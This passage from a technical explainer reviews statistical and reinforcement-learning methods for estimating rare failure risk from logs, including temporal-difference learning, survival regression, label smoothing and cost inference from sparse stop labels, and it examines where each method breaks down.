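Now suppose the log instead has 1,000 independent observations of each stage. About 100 of them lead on to the next stage, so each probability is fairly well known. When probabilities are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add, and the relative standard error of the product is

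$$\sqrt{3\times\frac{1-0.1}{1000\times 0.1}}\approx 0.16.$$

Reaching 16 per cent by counting falls would take about 37,000 episodes.

The gain depends on where the observations of the later stages come from. If all 3,000 episodes start at the beginning, about 300 reach the second stage, 30 reach the third and three end in a fall. Multiplying the three frequencies gives

$$\frac{300}{3000}\times\frac{30}{300}\times\frac{3}{30}=\frac{3}{3000},$$

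which is the direct count again, with the same 58 per cent error. The chain only helps if the log contains later stages that the robot reached by other routes.

In the earlier example, the robot took 1,000 steps on a wet floor and fell twice, so a direct estimate of the risk has a relative standard error of about 71 per cent. Suppose it also stumbled on 20 of those steps, and that the whole log contains 500 stumbles, 50 of which ended in a fall. The chained estimate is 20/1,000 times 50/500, again 2 in 1,000, but its relative standard error is only about 26 per cent. However, this estimate assumes that a stumble on a wet floor is no more likely to end in a fall than a stumble elsewhere.

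### Temporal-difference learning

Most logs don't come divided into stages. Temporal-difference learning applies the same idea to every pair of successive states. Let F(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s will end in a failure. It satisfies

$$F(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,c+(1-d)\,F(s')\,\big],$$

where s' is the next state, c is 1 if the step is a failure, and d is 1 if the episode terminates. This is the target for value functions from earlier, with cost in place of reward and no discounting.

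The direct method, Monte Carlo estimation, fits F(s) to the final outcomes of the episodes that passed through s. Temporal-difference learning fits F(s) to the prediction at the next state. With temporal-difference learning, a posture can therefore have a high predicted risk even when every recorded episode that passed through it ended safely, if it often leads to postures from which other episodes ended in a fall.

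With a finite number of states, least-squares temporal-difference learning finds all the predictions at once. It counts how often each state leads to each other state, puts these frequencies into the equation above, and solves the resulting linear system. Running very many rollouts in a simulator with the same transition frequencies would give the same predictions. A world model therefore already joins the stages when it generates a rollout, and it benefits from the same pooling of data if its one-step predictions are accurate.

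### How much data can this save?

Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, compared the two methods as the number of states n grows. To keep the relative error fixed, direct counting often needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/F, and F can shrink exponentially with n. The least-squares method needs a number of recorded transitions that grows no faster than n³. For the probability of ending in a particular state, they bound its relative variance, before division by the number of samples, by

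$$\frac{\sigma^2}{F^2}\le\frac{C}{\alpha}\,e^{(\ln c)^2/\beta}\,n^3.$$

The constants come from three assumptions, and none of them may depend on n:

- Every state from which the episode can continue is the starting point of at least a share α/n of the recorded pieces.
- A path of fairly likely transitions, each with probability at least c, connects any such state to any other state.
- Long jumps are very unlikely. The probability of a transition between two states that are d likely steps apart is at most C·exp(−βd²).

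The result was unexpected because standard worst-case theory for linear systems, which allows for arbitrary errors, suggests that small errors in the transition frequencies could cause enormous errors in F. Here, though, the frequency of a rare transition varies little in absolute terms, and two states that rarely follow each other directly are usually connected through intermediate ones.

Cheng and Weare tested this on a line of n = 20, 40 or 80 states, where the process either moves to a neighbouring state or stays put at each step. The process tends to stay near the middle or either end, and the time to escape these regions grows exponentially with n. One task was to estimate the probability of reaching the far end before the near end, which is tiny when the process starts beside the near end. The relative variance of direct counting grew exponentially with n, while the least-squares method's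 grew more slowly than n³. The same was true for estimates of the average time to reach either end.

In these tests, the samples started equally often in every state between the two ends. When they instead started in each state as often as the process naturally visits it, the error of the least-squares method also grew exponentially. With 80 states and about five million sampled transitions, the method usually produced no estimate. A log of a good walking policy resembles this case, because almost every step starts from a steady posture. Cheng and Weare expect somewhat different results when the samples come from a single long recording, but the states between a stumble and a fall would still be scarce.

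The time between the two states in a pair also matters. In a slower version of the line with 40 states, pairing states about 30 steps apart gave the lowest error. Over a single step the process mostly stayed where it was, and with very long gaps the method turned into direct counting.

### When do different episodes share a path?

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how large the benefit is for a given process. Their main example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout page. Suppose the shop shows each version 1,000 times, one visitor in ten clicks through, and one in 20 of those buys. Each version then produces about five sales, and the direct estimate of its sales rate has a relative standard error of 45 per cent. Temporal-difference learning reduces the error to about 10 per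 cent by multiplying each version's own click rate by a purchase rate estimated from all 10,000 checkout visits.

For any two states s and s', they define a coupling coefficient

$$C(s,s')=\frac{\text{expected visits to } s' \text{ that come after a visit to } s}{\text{expected visits to } s'}.$$

With a large log, the ratio of temporal-difference learning's squared error at s to direct counting's is a weighted average of C(s, s') over the states s' that follow s. The weights are largest for states that an episode is likely to visit after s and whose next step adds most to the uncertainty. If only a tenth of all visits to those states come through s, temporal-difference learning's squared error is a tenth of direct counting's. If paths from different starting states never meet before the end, every C(s, s') is 1 and the two methods give identical estimates.

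Temporal-difference learning helps even more when comparing two starting points. In a simulated process with 120 steps and five states per step, it cut the squared error of individual estimates about fivefold and that of the difference between two estimates up to a hundredfold. Once paths from the two starting points reach the same state, the same prediction applies to both, and its error cancels in the difference. An engineer may therefore need much less data to tell which of two actions is safer in a given state than to estimate the risk of either.

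### Survival regression, line by line

A single probability F(s) doesn't show when a failure is likely to happen. Maystre and Russo (2022), in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, predict a whole sequence of hazards from each state. Let h(k|x) be the probability of a failure exactly k steps from now, given that the system is in state x now and survives the first k − 1 steps. The survival probability S(k|x) is, as before, the product of 1 − h(j|x) over the first k steps, and it must satisfy S(k|x) = E[S(k − 1|x')]. In words, the chance of surviving ten steps from here equals the average chance of surviving nine steps from the next state. Their algorithm, temporally consistent survival regression (TCSR), uses this condition to make training labels:

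1. Cut every episode into pairs of successive states (x, x') and choose initial weights θ for the hazard model.
2. For one step ahead, set the target y₁ to 1 if x' is a failure and to 0 otherwise. Give this target a weight of 1.
3. For each k from 2 up to a maximum K, set the target y_k to the model's own prediction h(k − 1|x') and its weight w_k to S(k − 2|x').
4. Refit the model by minimising the weighted cross-entropy

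$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\Big[-y_k\ln h_\theta(k|x)-(1-y_k)\ln\big(1-h_\theta(k|x)\big)\Big].$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new predictions until they stop changing.

Only the first target is recorded, and the others are soft labels, which are probabilities instead of zeros and ones. Each weight is the predicted chance of surviving long enough to face that hazard. Suppose the current model predicts hazards of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 for a stumbling robot's next three steps. The table shows the labels for a state x just before the stumble and for one just before a fall.

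| Steps ahead from x | Target if x' is the stumble | Weight | Target if x' is a fall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.855 | none | 0 |

TCSR can use censored episodes without special treatment. When a walk stops at a time limit, the direct method can use it only for the steps before the limit. TCSR also uses the last recorded pair, with its predictions at the final state replacing the unrecorded future. But if the log records a time limit as a failure, the false label spreads to earlier states.

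TCSR models only one kind of ending. Modeling a robot that can either fall or reach a goal would require a separate hazard for each outcome, an extension that Maystre and Russo consider straightforward.

They proved that the algorithm converges after K rounds if the model has separate weights for each number of steps ahead and the data do not separate failures perfectly. The proof does not cover most survival models in use, including the one in their experiments, because those models share weights across time. However, they never saw the algorithm fail to converge.

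The task in their first experiment was to rank medical treatments in simulated data. Each treatment makes a patient either healthy, with a risk of 0.02 per step, or sick, with a risk of 0.04. Each treatment had ten patients, followed for five steps, so the average treatment had only about one event. Adding treatments did not improve the ranking by direct estimation, which statisticians call landmarking when it uses every intermediate state. TCSR's ranking improved steadily with more treatments, because it used patients from all of them to estimate the risk in each state.

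The results on real patients were more mixed. Among 312 people with a rare liver disease, whose records included 12 changing measurements, TCSR predicted survival better than landmarking. Among 467 people with HIV, whose records included only one changing measurement, it did about as well as a model that used only the first visit. In both groups over 40 per cent of the patients had an event, so events were far more common than in a robot's log.

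A rollout needs only the hazard one step ahead, and TCSR fits that hazard to the same recorded labels as ordinary logistic regression. Its one-step predictions are therefore no better when it has separate weights for each number of steps ahead. TCSR improves the longer predictions, which can cover the rest of an episode after a short rollout ends. These predictions assume that the logging policy keeps choosing the actions. Maystre and Russo also describe a version that takes an action as well as a state, but it still assumes that the logging policy chooses every later action.

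### A slower copy of the model

Refitting the whole model in every round is slow for a large neural network. The alternative is to update the network a little after each batch and compute new soft labels at once, but the labels then move whenever the network does. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024), in *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, compute the labels with a second, delayed copy of the network, a device borrowed from deep reinforcement learning. After each update, the copy's weights φ move a small fraction ρ of the way towards the trained weights θ:

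$$\varphi\leftarrow\rho\,\theta+(1-\rho)\,\varphi.$$

They also mix the soft labels with recorded outcomes. A parameter λ sets the proportions, from soft labels alone at λ = 0 to recorded outcomes alone (landmarking) at λ = 1.

Their data came from simulated aircraft engines, Scania trucks, users of a music service and a random process. They compared three ways of training a standard hazard network on 68 combinations of dataset, accuracy measure, starting time and prediction window. The delayed copy gave the best average result in 61 of them. With a second type of network, it was best in only 42, and ordinary training was best in 24.

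The truck data are the closest match to a log with rare failures, with 475 repairs of one engine component among 5,000 vehicles. The delayed copy was best in all 18 comparisons that used the first network, though only seven of those wins were statistically significant. Ordinary training was best in 15 of the 18 comparisons that used the second network. Temporal consistency is therefore not guaranteed to help when failures are scarce, and engineers should compare it with ordinary training on their own data.

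The speed at which the copy followed the network made a large difference on long sequences. In random processes of up to 100 steps, the model ranked 66% of pairs in the right order when the copy updated immediately, 73% at ρ = 0.1 and 68% at ρ = 0.01. Predictions from models trained on different samples also varied about a quarter as much at ρ = 0.1 as with immediate updates. At ρ = 0.01, the copy was so far behind that its labels were out of date. On small datasets, the original method of refitting the whole model in each round generally still worked best.

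### Early warnings in intensive care

Hospital alarms usually make a simpler prediction, such as whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. The training label is 1 during the 12 hours before a failure and 0 earlier. This jump is artificial, because a patient 11 hours and 55 minutes before a failure looks almost the same as one 12 hours and 5 minutes before it.

Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, replace the jump with a curve that rises towards the event. If u is the time left until the event, their best version uses

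$$q(u)=\frac{e^{-\gamma u}-e^{-\gamma u_{\max}}}{1-e^{-\gamma u_{\max}}}\quad\text{for } 0\le u\le u_{\max},$$

and 0 for earlier times. In the experiments, u_max was twice the warning period, and γ set how steeply the curve rises. This differs from the reward smoothing described earlier, which spreads a fixed total over neighbouring steps.

Temporal label smoothing did better than class weights, focal loss and several survival methods on two collections of intensive-care records, one with over 33,000 admissions and one with about 40,000. The tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 12 hours, for which 4.3 per cent of time points had a positive label, and death within 24 hours, for which 2.1 per cent did. The method cut missed events by up to half compared with earlier approaches. Its smoothing curve directs training towards the hours when warning signs are strongest.

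However, the output is no longer the probability of a failure within the warning period. With γ equal to 1 per warning period, the label six hours before a circulatory failure is 0.54, so even a model that could predict the failure with certainty would output 0.54. The labels before each failure also add up to about 31 per cent less than the original labels, which lowers the average prediction by the same proportion. A safety estimate would need a separate step to turn these scores into probabilities.

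In *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024) trained hazard models on similar tasks and ran into a new form of class imbalance. A patient who deteriorates 50 time steps from now contributes one positive label and 49 negative ones. With ordinary training, the hazard model did not converge for predicting death. For predicting the start of mechanical ventilation, it scored 21.5 on a measure that rewards finding events with few false alarms, while a model that predicts only whether the event will occur within the warning period scored 34.3.

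Two changes closed the gap. Setting the network's initial output to the base rate for each number of steps ahead raised the score to 31.3 and made training converge on every task. Leaving out hazards beyond the 12-hour warning period raised it to 34.5. The same imbalance would be more severe for a walking robot with 1,000-step episodes.

One form of label smoothing blurs the time of a failure instead of its probability. The blur is wider for more distant events, and the label probabilities for each observed failure still add up to one over all future times. This suits a safety estimate better, although it can move some of the probability into or out of a fixed prediction window.

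### Learning the approach to failure without labels

If failures develop gradually, a network can learn the patterns that precede them before anyone labels the failures. *HEPA* (Petersen, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on sensor recordings in two phases. In the first, an encoder compresses the recording so far into a code of 256 numbers, and a small predictor uses it to estimate the code of a future stretch. Predicting the code instead of the raw readings lets the encoder ignore unpredictable noise. In the second phase, *HEPA* freezes the encoder and trains only the predictor and a final layer on labelled events. The model outputs a sequence of hazards, which the survival formula turns into a failure probability for each time window.

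HEPA was compared with four other models on 14 datasets, including ones on engine failures, cyberattacks and heart arrhythmias. Its AUC, averaged over prediction windows, was the best or tied for best on ten datasets when all labels were available and on six when only a tenth were.

On simulated aircraft engines, HEPA reached an AUC of 0.724 with labels for only two of 85 engines, compared with 0.786 with all the labels. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the model kept about 78 per cent of its advantage over chance. On a harder set of engines with two possible faults, the AUC fell from 0.853 with all the labels to 0.635 with two labelled engines out of 100, so the model kept 38 per cent of its advantage. In both cases, the encoder had also trained on unlabelled recordings of all the other engines, which ran until they failed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can manage with few failure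 labels, but it doesn't show that a model can manage with few failures.

Petersen and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much information about an event the encoder retains. The bound drops as the error of the first training phase grows, at a rate proportional to a constant that is larger for rarer events. For a fall at the next step with a base rate of 1 in 20,000, the constant is at least 10,000, while the outcome contains only about 0.0005 units of information. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for an event this rare unless the error is tiny, although the encoder may still work well in practice.

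HEPA's probabilities also need correction, because training gives the rarer outcome extra weight, which distorts them as described in the previous section. On five datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. A correction fitted on held-out data reduced the gap for one set of engines from 0.27 to below 0.05.

### Where the chain breaks

All of these methods depend on visible signs before the failure. Petersen and colleagues tried using HEPA to predict epileptic seizures from 16 seconds of electrical readings from the scalp, which contain almost no reliable warning. Its AUC was 0.497, no better than guessing. Similarly, if a robot's motor cable snapped in mid-stride, the steps before the failure would be ordinary, so only the number of snapped cables in the log could help estimate the risk.

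A missing stage is just as serious. If the log contains slips and stumbles but no falls, every recorded target in TCSR is 0. The predictions one step ahead go to 0, the next round copies them to the preceding states, and eventually the model wrongly predicts no risk anywhere, even though its predictions are consistent with one another.

Observations of a late stage can still put an upper bound on the risk when they contain no failures. In the three-stage example, 1,000 observations of the third stage without a fall would put the probability of falling from that stage below about 0.3 per cent. If the first two probabilities are 0.1, the risk per episode is then below about 3 in 100,000, whereas 3,000 whole episodes without a fall only show that it is below 1 in 1,000. The lower bound holds only if every fall has to pass through the third stage.

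Hidden differences between episodes can make a chained estimate far too low. Suppose half of a fleet of robots have a worn joint that no sensor measures. Each of the three stages leads to the next with probability 0.19 in a worn robot and 0.01 in a sound one. If the log has equally many observations of each stage from both kinds, the estimated probability for each stage is 0.1, and multiplying the three gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. The true average is 3.4 in 1,000, because a robot that has passed the first stage is probably worn and therefore more likely to pass the others. Cheikhi and Russo point out that an equivalent error arises in the web-page example if the page a visitor saw first also affects the decision at the checkout.

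Including more history in the state would address this, but it reduces the data saving. If the state at the checkout records which page the visitor came from, the 100 versions no longer share any data, and temporal-difference learning gives the same answer as direct counting. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how much history to include. The same tradeoff applies to a world model with a long memory, which can distinguish more situations but has fewer examples of each.

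Fitting predictions to other predictions, which researchers call bootstrapping, also spreads errors backwards. If a model predicts twice the true risk for the last stage, it doubles the predicted risk at every earlier state that leads there. In the three-stage example, weighting failures by 100 in the last stage alone would raise the predicted risk of the whole chain from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. Small errors compound too. If each state's prediction is 1 per cent too high relative to the next one, the prediction 100 steps before a failure is 2.7 times too high.

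Long recordings make this worse. Yèche and colleagues found TCSR unstable and slow to converge on intensive-care records, which are much longer than the sequences of at most 16 visits in the original medical tests. A delayed copy of the network makes the labels steadier but does not correct a wrong prediction at the end of the chain. Landmarking avoids the problem because it uses only recorded outcomes. If its predictions differ greatly from the bootstrapped ones on held-out episodes, that is a sign that errors have spread or that the state leaves out something important.

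## What can be done when the log has few failure labels or none?

The methods above need logs that record failures at the right step, but many logs don't do this. Some record only that somebody stopped the episode at an unsafe moment, not which earlier steps led there. In others, a supervisor stepped in before a failure could happen, or the machine never failed during recording.

### Turning one stop label into step costs

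Suppose a safety monitor halts a simulated car whenever it comes too close to another vehicle. The log then has a cost of 1 at the last step of each halted episode and 0 everywhere else. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread that single cost over the earlier steps. Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), has three stages:

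1. Cut every unsafe episode at its first violation and give it a total cost C of 1. Safe episodes get 0.
2. Train a sequence model, a network that processes a recording step by step, to predict C. If Ĉ_t is its prediction after step t, the cost of that step is the change in the prediction:

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},\qquad \hat C_{-1}=0.$$

The last step T also receives the remaining error, C − Ĉ_T.

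3. Train a policy on the log with these new costs, using any offline method that accepts a cost limit.

The table shows stage 2 applied to two invented five-step episodes. In both, the car closes in on a lorry at the third step. In the first, it keeps going until the monitor halts it, and in the second, it brakes in time.

| Step | Prediction, halted episode | Step cost | Prediction, safe episode | Step cost |
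|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.00 |

Braking has a negative cost because it lowers the predicted risk. A hazard cannot be negative, so putting these step costs into the survival formula would give meaningless results. If the sequence model were perfect, the step costs at each step after the first would average zero over the whole log, because each prediction would already equal the average of the predictions that could follow it. A termination predictor still has to learn from the original stop labels. The new costs are useful for training a cost value function. Without them, the only non-zero costs would come at the end of halted episodes.

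### A guarantee that holds for any sequence model

Gelo and colleagues prove that the step costs in each episode add up to the episode's original cost. They conclude that redistributing the cost changes neither which policies satisfy the cost limit nor which policy is best. The proof does not depend on the sequence model's accuracy, because the correction at the last step offsets any error.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not ensure that the costs fall on the right steps. A model that always predicts 0 leaves the original label where it was. A worse result is possible because the method cuts unsafe episodes short and the published loss compares only the prediction for the complete recording with the outcome. If all safe episodes run to the time limit, a model could learn that any recording shorter than the limit is unsafe. It would then predict 1 after the first step of every episode.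 The totals would still be correct, but the first step would get the whole cost, and safe episodes would get −1 at the end.

The guarantee also covers policies that did not produce the log, but only if their episodes get the last-step correction too. The correction requires knowing whether each episode ended in a violation, which is what a safety estimate is supposed to predict.

Discounting breaks the equality. Gelo and colleagues define the cost limit with a discount factor γ below 1, but their proof adds up undiscounted costs. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

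$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\tilde c_t=\gamma^T C+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\hat C_t.$$

The first term on the right is the original discounted cost, and the second is an extra term that is positive whenever the predictions are. With γ = 0.99 and a constant prediction of 0.05, a safe episode of 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.05 instead of 0. The discounted cost of an episode with a violation at step 500 rises from 0.007 to 0.056. A policy can therefore meet a limit of 0.01 under the original costs but exceed it under the new ones. Using Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1}/γ as the step cost would restore the equality.

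### The highway and robot-arm tests

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on a simulated highway and a simulated robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. For each task, they generated 5,000 episodes using policies trained for the task without regard to safety. On the highway, coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle counted as a violation, even without a crash.

They compared RCI with three baselines that used the same policy-learning method:

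- **Reward only** ignored costs.
- **Sparse** used the original stop labels.
- **Hazard** added the outputs of two classifiers. One predicted whether a step belonged to an unsafe episode and the other whether it was the stopping point. Both used focal loss, which distorts probabilities.

Gelo and colleagues report that violation rates fell roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the highway, returns did not differ significantly from those of the reward-only policy (p = 0.35), but with so few training runs, the comparison could miss a moderate loss. RCI also had fewer violations than the other methods whether the log came from trained driving, random actions or an equal mixture of the two. The learned cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic, whereas the cost learned from sparse labels stayed near zero until just before the stop. This suggests that the sequence model did not learn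 the shortcut based on recording length.

For each method, the researchers trained policies under several cost limits and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. To choose it, they presumably ran the policies in the simulator, which an engineer with only a log cannot do.

The label-noise tests first moved each stopping point by up to 15 steps in either direction, then flipped the safety labels of a random 20 per cent of episodes. Violations rose more sharply for the sparse and hazard baselines than for RCI. However, violations were frequent in these logs, and the same flipping would do far more damage when failures are rare. In the walking robot's log of 975 safe walks and 50 falls, it would label 10 falls as safe and 195 safe walks as falls, so 83 per cent of the resulting fall labels would be wrong.

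### Methods that query a labeller

Two earlier methods also learn step costs from coarse labels, but they request new labels while the policy trains. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, multiply where RCI adds. Their network gives every step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors up to step t is the predicted probability that no violation has happened yet:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\hat P_k^{\Delta}.$$

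The model is trained with cross-entropy on labels for whole episodes or their opening stretches. If a labeller accepts the first 20 steps and rejects the first 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40, but the labels don't show at which step.

The factors in this formula describe steps that have already happened, although it looks like the survival formula with 1 − P̂ᐞ in place of the hazard. A perfect TraCeS network would output 1 at every step before a violation and 0 at the violation, even if the robot had been about to fall for some time. The network is therefore a cost predictor that could detect violations in a rollout, but it doesn't estimate the risk of future ones.

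The labels constrain only the product of the per-step factors. If a 20-step stretch has a predicted 50 per cent chance of no violation, one step could have a factor of 0.5 and the rest a factor of 1, or all 20 could have a factor of about 0.966. Other episodes help distinguish these cases, because steps that are common in accepted episodes end up with factors near 1. Low and colleagues found that the cost derived from the factors usually peaked near the true violation, but they describe it as a surrogate rather than a recovery of the hidden cost.

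TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated tasks in which an episode became unacceptable when a hidden total cost passed 25. Policies trained with TraCeS stayed below that limit on average in all 12 tasks, compared with five for a simpler network trained to learn the cost and the limit directly. TraCeS needed labels for between 2,600 and 8,800 episodes per task, and each episode in the 1,000-step tasks could carry up to 50 labels. Its accuracy before any queries is more relevant to a fixed log. After training on existing offline data, the TraCeS network classified 89 to 97 per cent of held-out episodes correctly. On the walking robot's log, always predicting "no fall" would be 95 per cent accurate.

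RLSF, a cruder method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on these noisy labels. With unlimited data, the classifier's predicted probability that a state-action pair is safe equals the share of the pair's appearances that fall in segments labelled safe. RLSF assigns the pair a cost of 1 if this probability is below one half and 0 otherwise.

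If the walking robot's log had only one label per walk, all 25,000 steps in the 50 failed walks would be labelled unsafe. These make up 2.5 per cent of the log, so the classifier's average predicted risk would be 500 times the true hazard. Counting a step as unsafe only when its predicted risk is above one half removes most of this error, because ordinary strides appear far more often in safe walks. The method fails when most trajectories are unsafe. In Younger's navigation data, about nine in ten trajectories contained a violation. With one label per trajectory, ordinary states would appear mostly in unsafe trajectories, and RLSF would assign them a cost of 1.

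Chirra and colleagues prove that the inferred cost can be too high but not too low if the labelled data cover every state. In a driving simulator, an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, so they used labels for single steps instead. They did the same in tasks with small obstacles. Both methods select episodes for labelling as the policy changes, which is not possible with a log once the labellers are no longer available. Gelo and colleagues did not compare RCI with either method.

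### Hidden costs that build up

A person who stops an episode may be reacting to much more than the last step. The Termination Markov Decision Process of Tennenholtz and colleagues represents this with a hidden cost c for each state and action. The costs accumulate, and the probability that the observer ends the episode at step h is

$$\rho_h=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(b-\sum_{t=1}^{h}c_t\big)}.$$

For example, suppose b is 7 and each harsh manoeuvre adds a cost of 2. The probability that a passenger stops the car at any step is then 0.09 per cent at first, 0.7 per cent after one harsh manoeuvre, 4.7 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three. Costs can also be negative, so that good driving makes up for earlier mistakes.

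Logistic regression on every step can estimate the costs, because steps without a stop are also evidence about them. But a step provides little information about the costs when a stop is very unlikely or almost certain. The bound on the error in each cost grows with √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)) over all possible histories and ρ is the stopping probability. If ρ were always one half, κ would be 4. If ρ were as low as 1 in 20,000 for some histories, κ would be at least 20,000, and the bound would be about 70 times as large.

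Tennenholtz and colleagues asked five people to mark moments of "continual discomfort" in recordings of a driving game, which produced 512 stops. They trained a simulated passenger on these stops and then trained driving policies with it. Their method scored 8.3, or 11.8 when it also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward, while a standard method that ignored the stops scored 4.9. Their method learned by continual trial and error, but the regression that estimates costs from the stops could run on a log. It would then predict when a passenger stops the car, not when the car crashes.

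### Interventions that hide failures

Suppose an operator had walked beside the robot and grabbed it in 60 walks. Without the operator, it would have fallen in 40 of those walks and recovered in the other 20. The log then contains only 10 falls in 1,025 walks, so the estimated fall rate is 1.0 per cent, although the robot on its own would fall in 4.9 per cent of walks. Treating the 60 interventions as ordinary time limits does not correct this, because survival methods assume that a censored episode was no more dangerous than the episodes that continued, and the operator stopped the most dangerous ones. Counting every intervention as a fall gives 6.8 per cent. Without further information, we can conclude from the log only that the rate is between 1.0 and 6.8 per cent, before any allowance for sampling error.

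Narrowing that range means working out which interventions prevented a failure. A cart moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. If it is heading for a wall 0.8 metres away, it has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. At 1.2 metres it can still stop, although a policy that brakes too late will crash.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give the usual definition. A state is feasible if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every future step from there, and infeasible if every policy eventually violates it. To compute this, they set h(s) to −1 in safe states and to 25 in violating ones, and find the worst value that the best policy cannot avoid:

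$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_t\,h(s_t).$$

A state is infeasible if this value is above zero. A learned version satisfies an equation much like the one for temporal-difference learning, but with a maximum where the sum was:

$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Keswani and colleagues train on logs that include unsafe trajectories, so the value 25 appears at the recorded violations and training spreads it back to the states before them. In a log without violations, h is −1 everywhere, so the solution is too, and every state looks feasible. Even a correct solution describes the best possible policy rather than giving a failure probability, and the target policy may be the one that brakes late.

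If a recording continues safely for a long time after a state, that state was survivable. In a log without failures, infeasible states can therefore appear only near the end of a recording, just before an intervention or some other cut. If nobody intervened, the log may contain no infeasible states, and the dangerous states are those the system never reached.

### Writing the missing labels

Xue and colleagues address both situations with a method called PROCO. Since the log does not show what a failure looks like, they take this from a written description of the constraint:

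1. Train seven dynamics models on the log and keep the best five.
2. Give a language model a description of the sensor readings and the constraint, and ask it to write a cost function that is somewhat more cautious than the constraint.
3. Check that the function flags every step in a small set of at most 100 unsafe ones, and that it also flags between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe steps. If not, report the percentages to the language model and try again, up to ten times.
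4. Start short rollouts from recorded states, add noise to the actions, and keep only the rollouts that the function marks as violations.
5. Train the feasibility values on the log and these generated failures together, and then train a policy on the log alone.

In one task a robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The language model's first function used exactly that distance and flagged 2 per cent of the safe steps. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the third used 0.45 metres. For a two-legged robot with a speed limit of 2.34, a function with a 5 per cent safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe steps and one with a 10 per cent margin caught 99, so the language model widened the margin to 15 per cent. These functions missed steps because the log records the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step.

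Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks by adding it to three existing offline methods. The table gives averages for FISOR, the method that improved most. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the worst return in the log and 1 is the best. A cost of up to 1 counts as safe, which appears to allow about ten violations per episode.

| Tasks | Cost, FISOR alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward, FISOR alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe with PROCO |
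|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 of 4 |
| Reaching a goal | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 4 of 4 |
| Pushing a box | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 4 of 4 |
| Moving below a speed limit | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |

FISOR alone was not safe on any of the 17 tasks. With PROCO it was safe on 15, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. In the button tasks the agents achieved almost nothing, so part of their safety came from inactivity. The other two methods became safe on 12 and 8 tasks. PROCO also made three results worse. One method's cost rose from 2.2 to 5.9 on Hopper, and two methods that had been safe on Walker2d became unsafe.

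Most of the improvement came from the cautious cost function. Relabeling the log with it, without any rollouts, cut FISOR's average cost from 10.7 to 1.3, and adding the rollouts lowered it to 0.6. The cost was 1.5 without the instruction to be cautious and 1.45 without the checks in step 3. Xue and colleagues point out that an engineer could write such a function by hand.

Xue and colleagues made the logs for these tests by deleting the unsafe steps from existing datasets, not by recording real interventions. This can leave the last moments before a violation in the log. A careful operator would step in earlier, so those moments would be missing from a real log.

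PROCO is designed to train cautious policies, and its labels would badly distort a safety estimate. A function that flags at least 10 per cent of safe steps would wrongly label at least 100,000 steps as violations in the walking robot's log of a million safe steps. Step 4 also discards every safe rollout, so the generated data cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur.

### Does the ensemble contain the true dynamics?

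Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO identifies every infeasible state if, among other conditions, the true next state is always among those the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this is rarely the case. The condition would be demanding even if the truth only had to lie between the lowest and highest of the five predictions. As a rough calculation, if the true value behaved like a sixth prediction from the same distribution, it would lie in that range two times in three for any one sensor reading. All 17 readings of Walker2d would do so at once in about one step in 1,000, assuming independent errors.

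Longer rollouts indirectly test whether the ensemble contains the true dynamics. If it did, they would reveal more infeasible states and make the policy safer. Instead, FISOR's average cost rose from 0.60 with one-step rollouts to 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. In one button task, the cost rose from 1.0 to 13.3. The speed-limit tasks showed no such increase.

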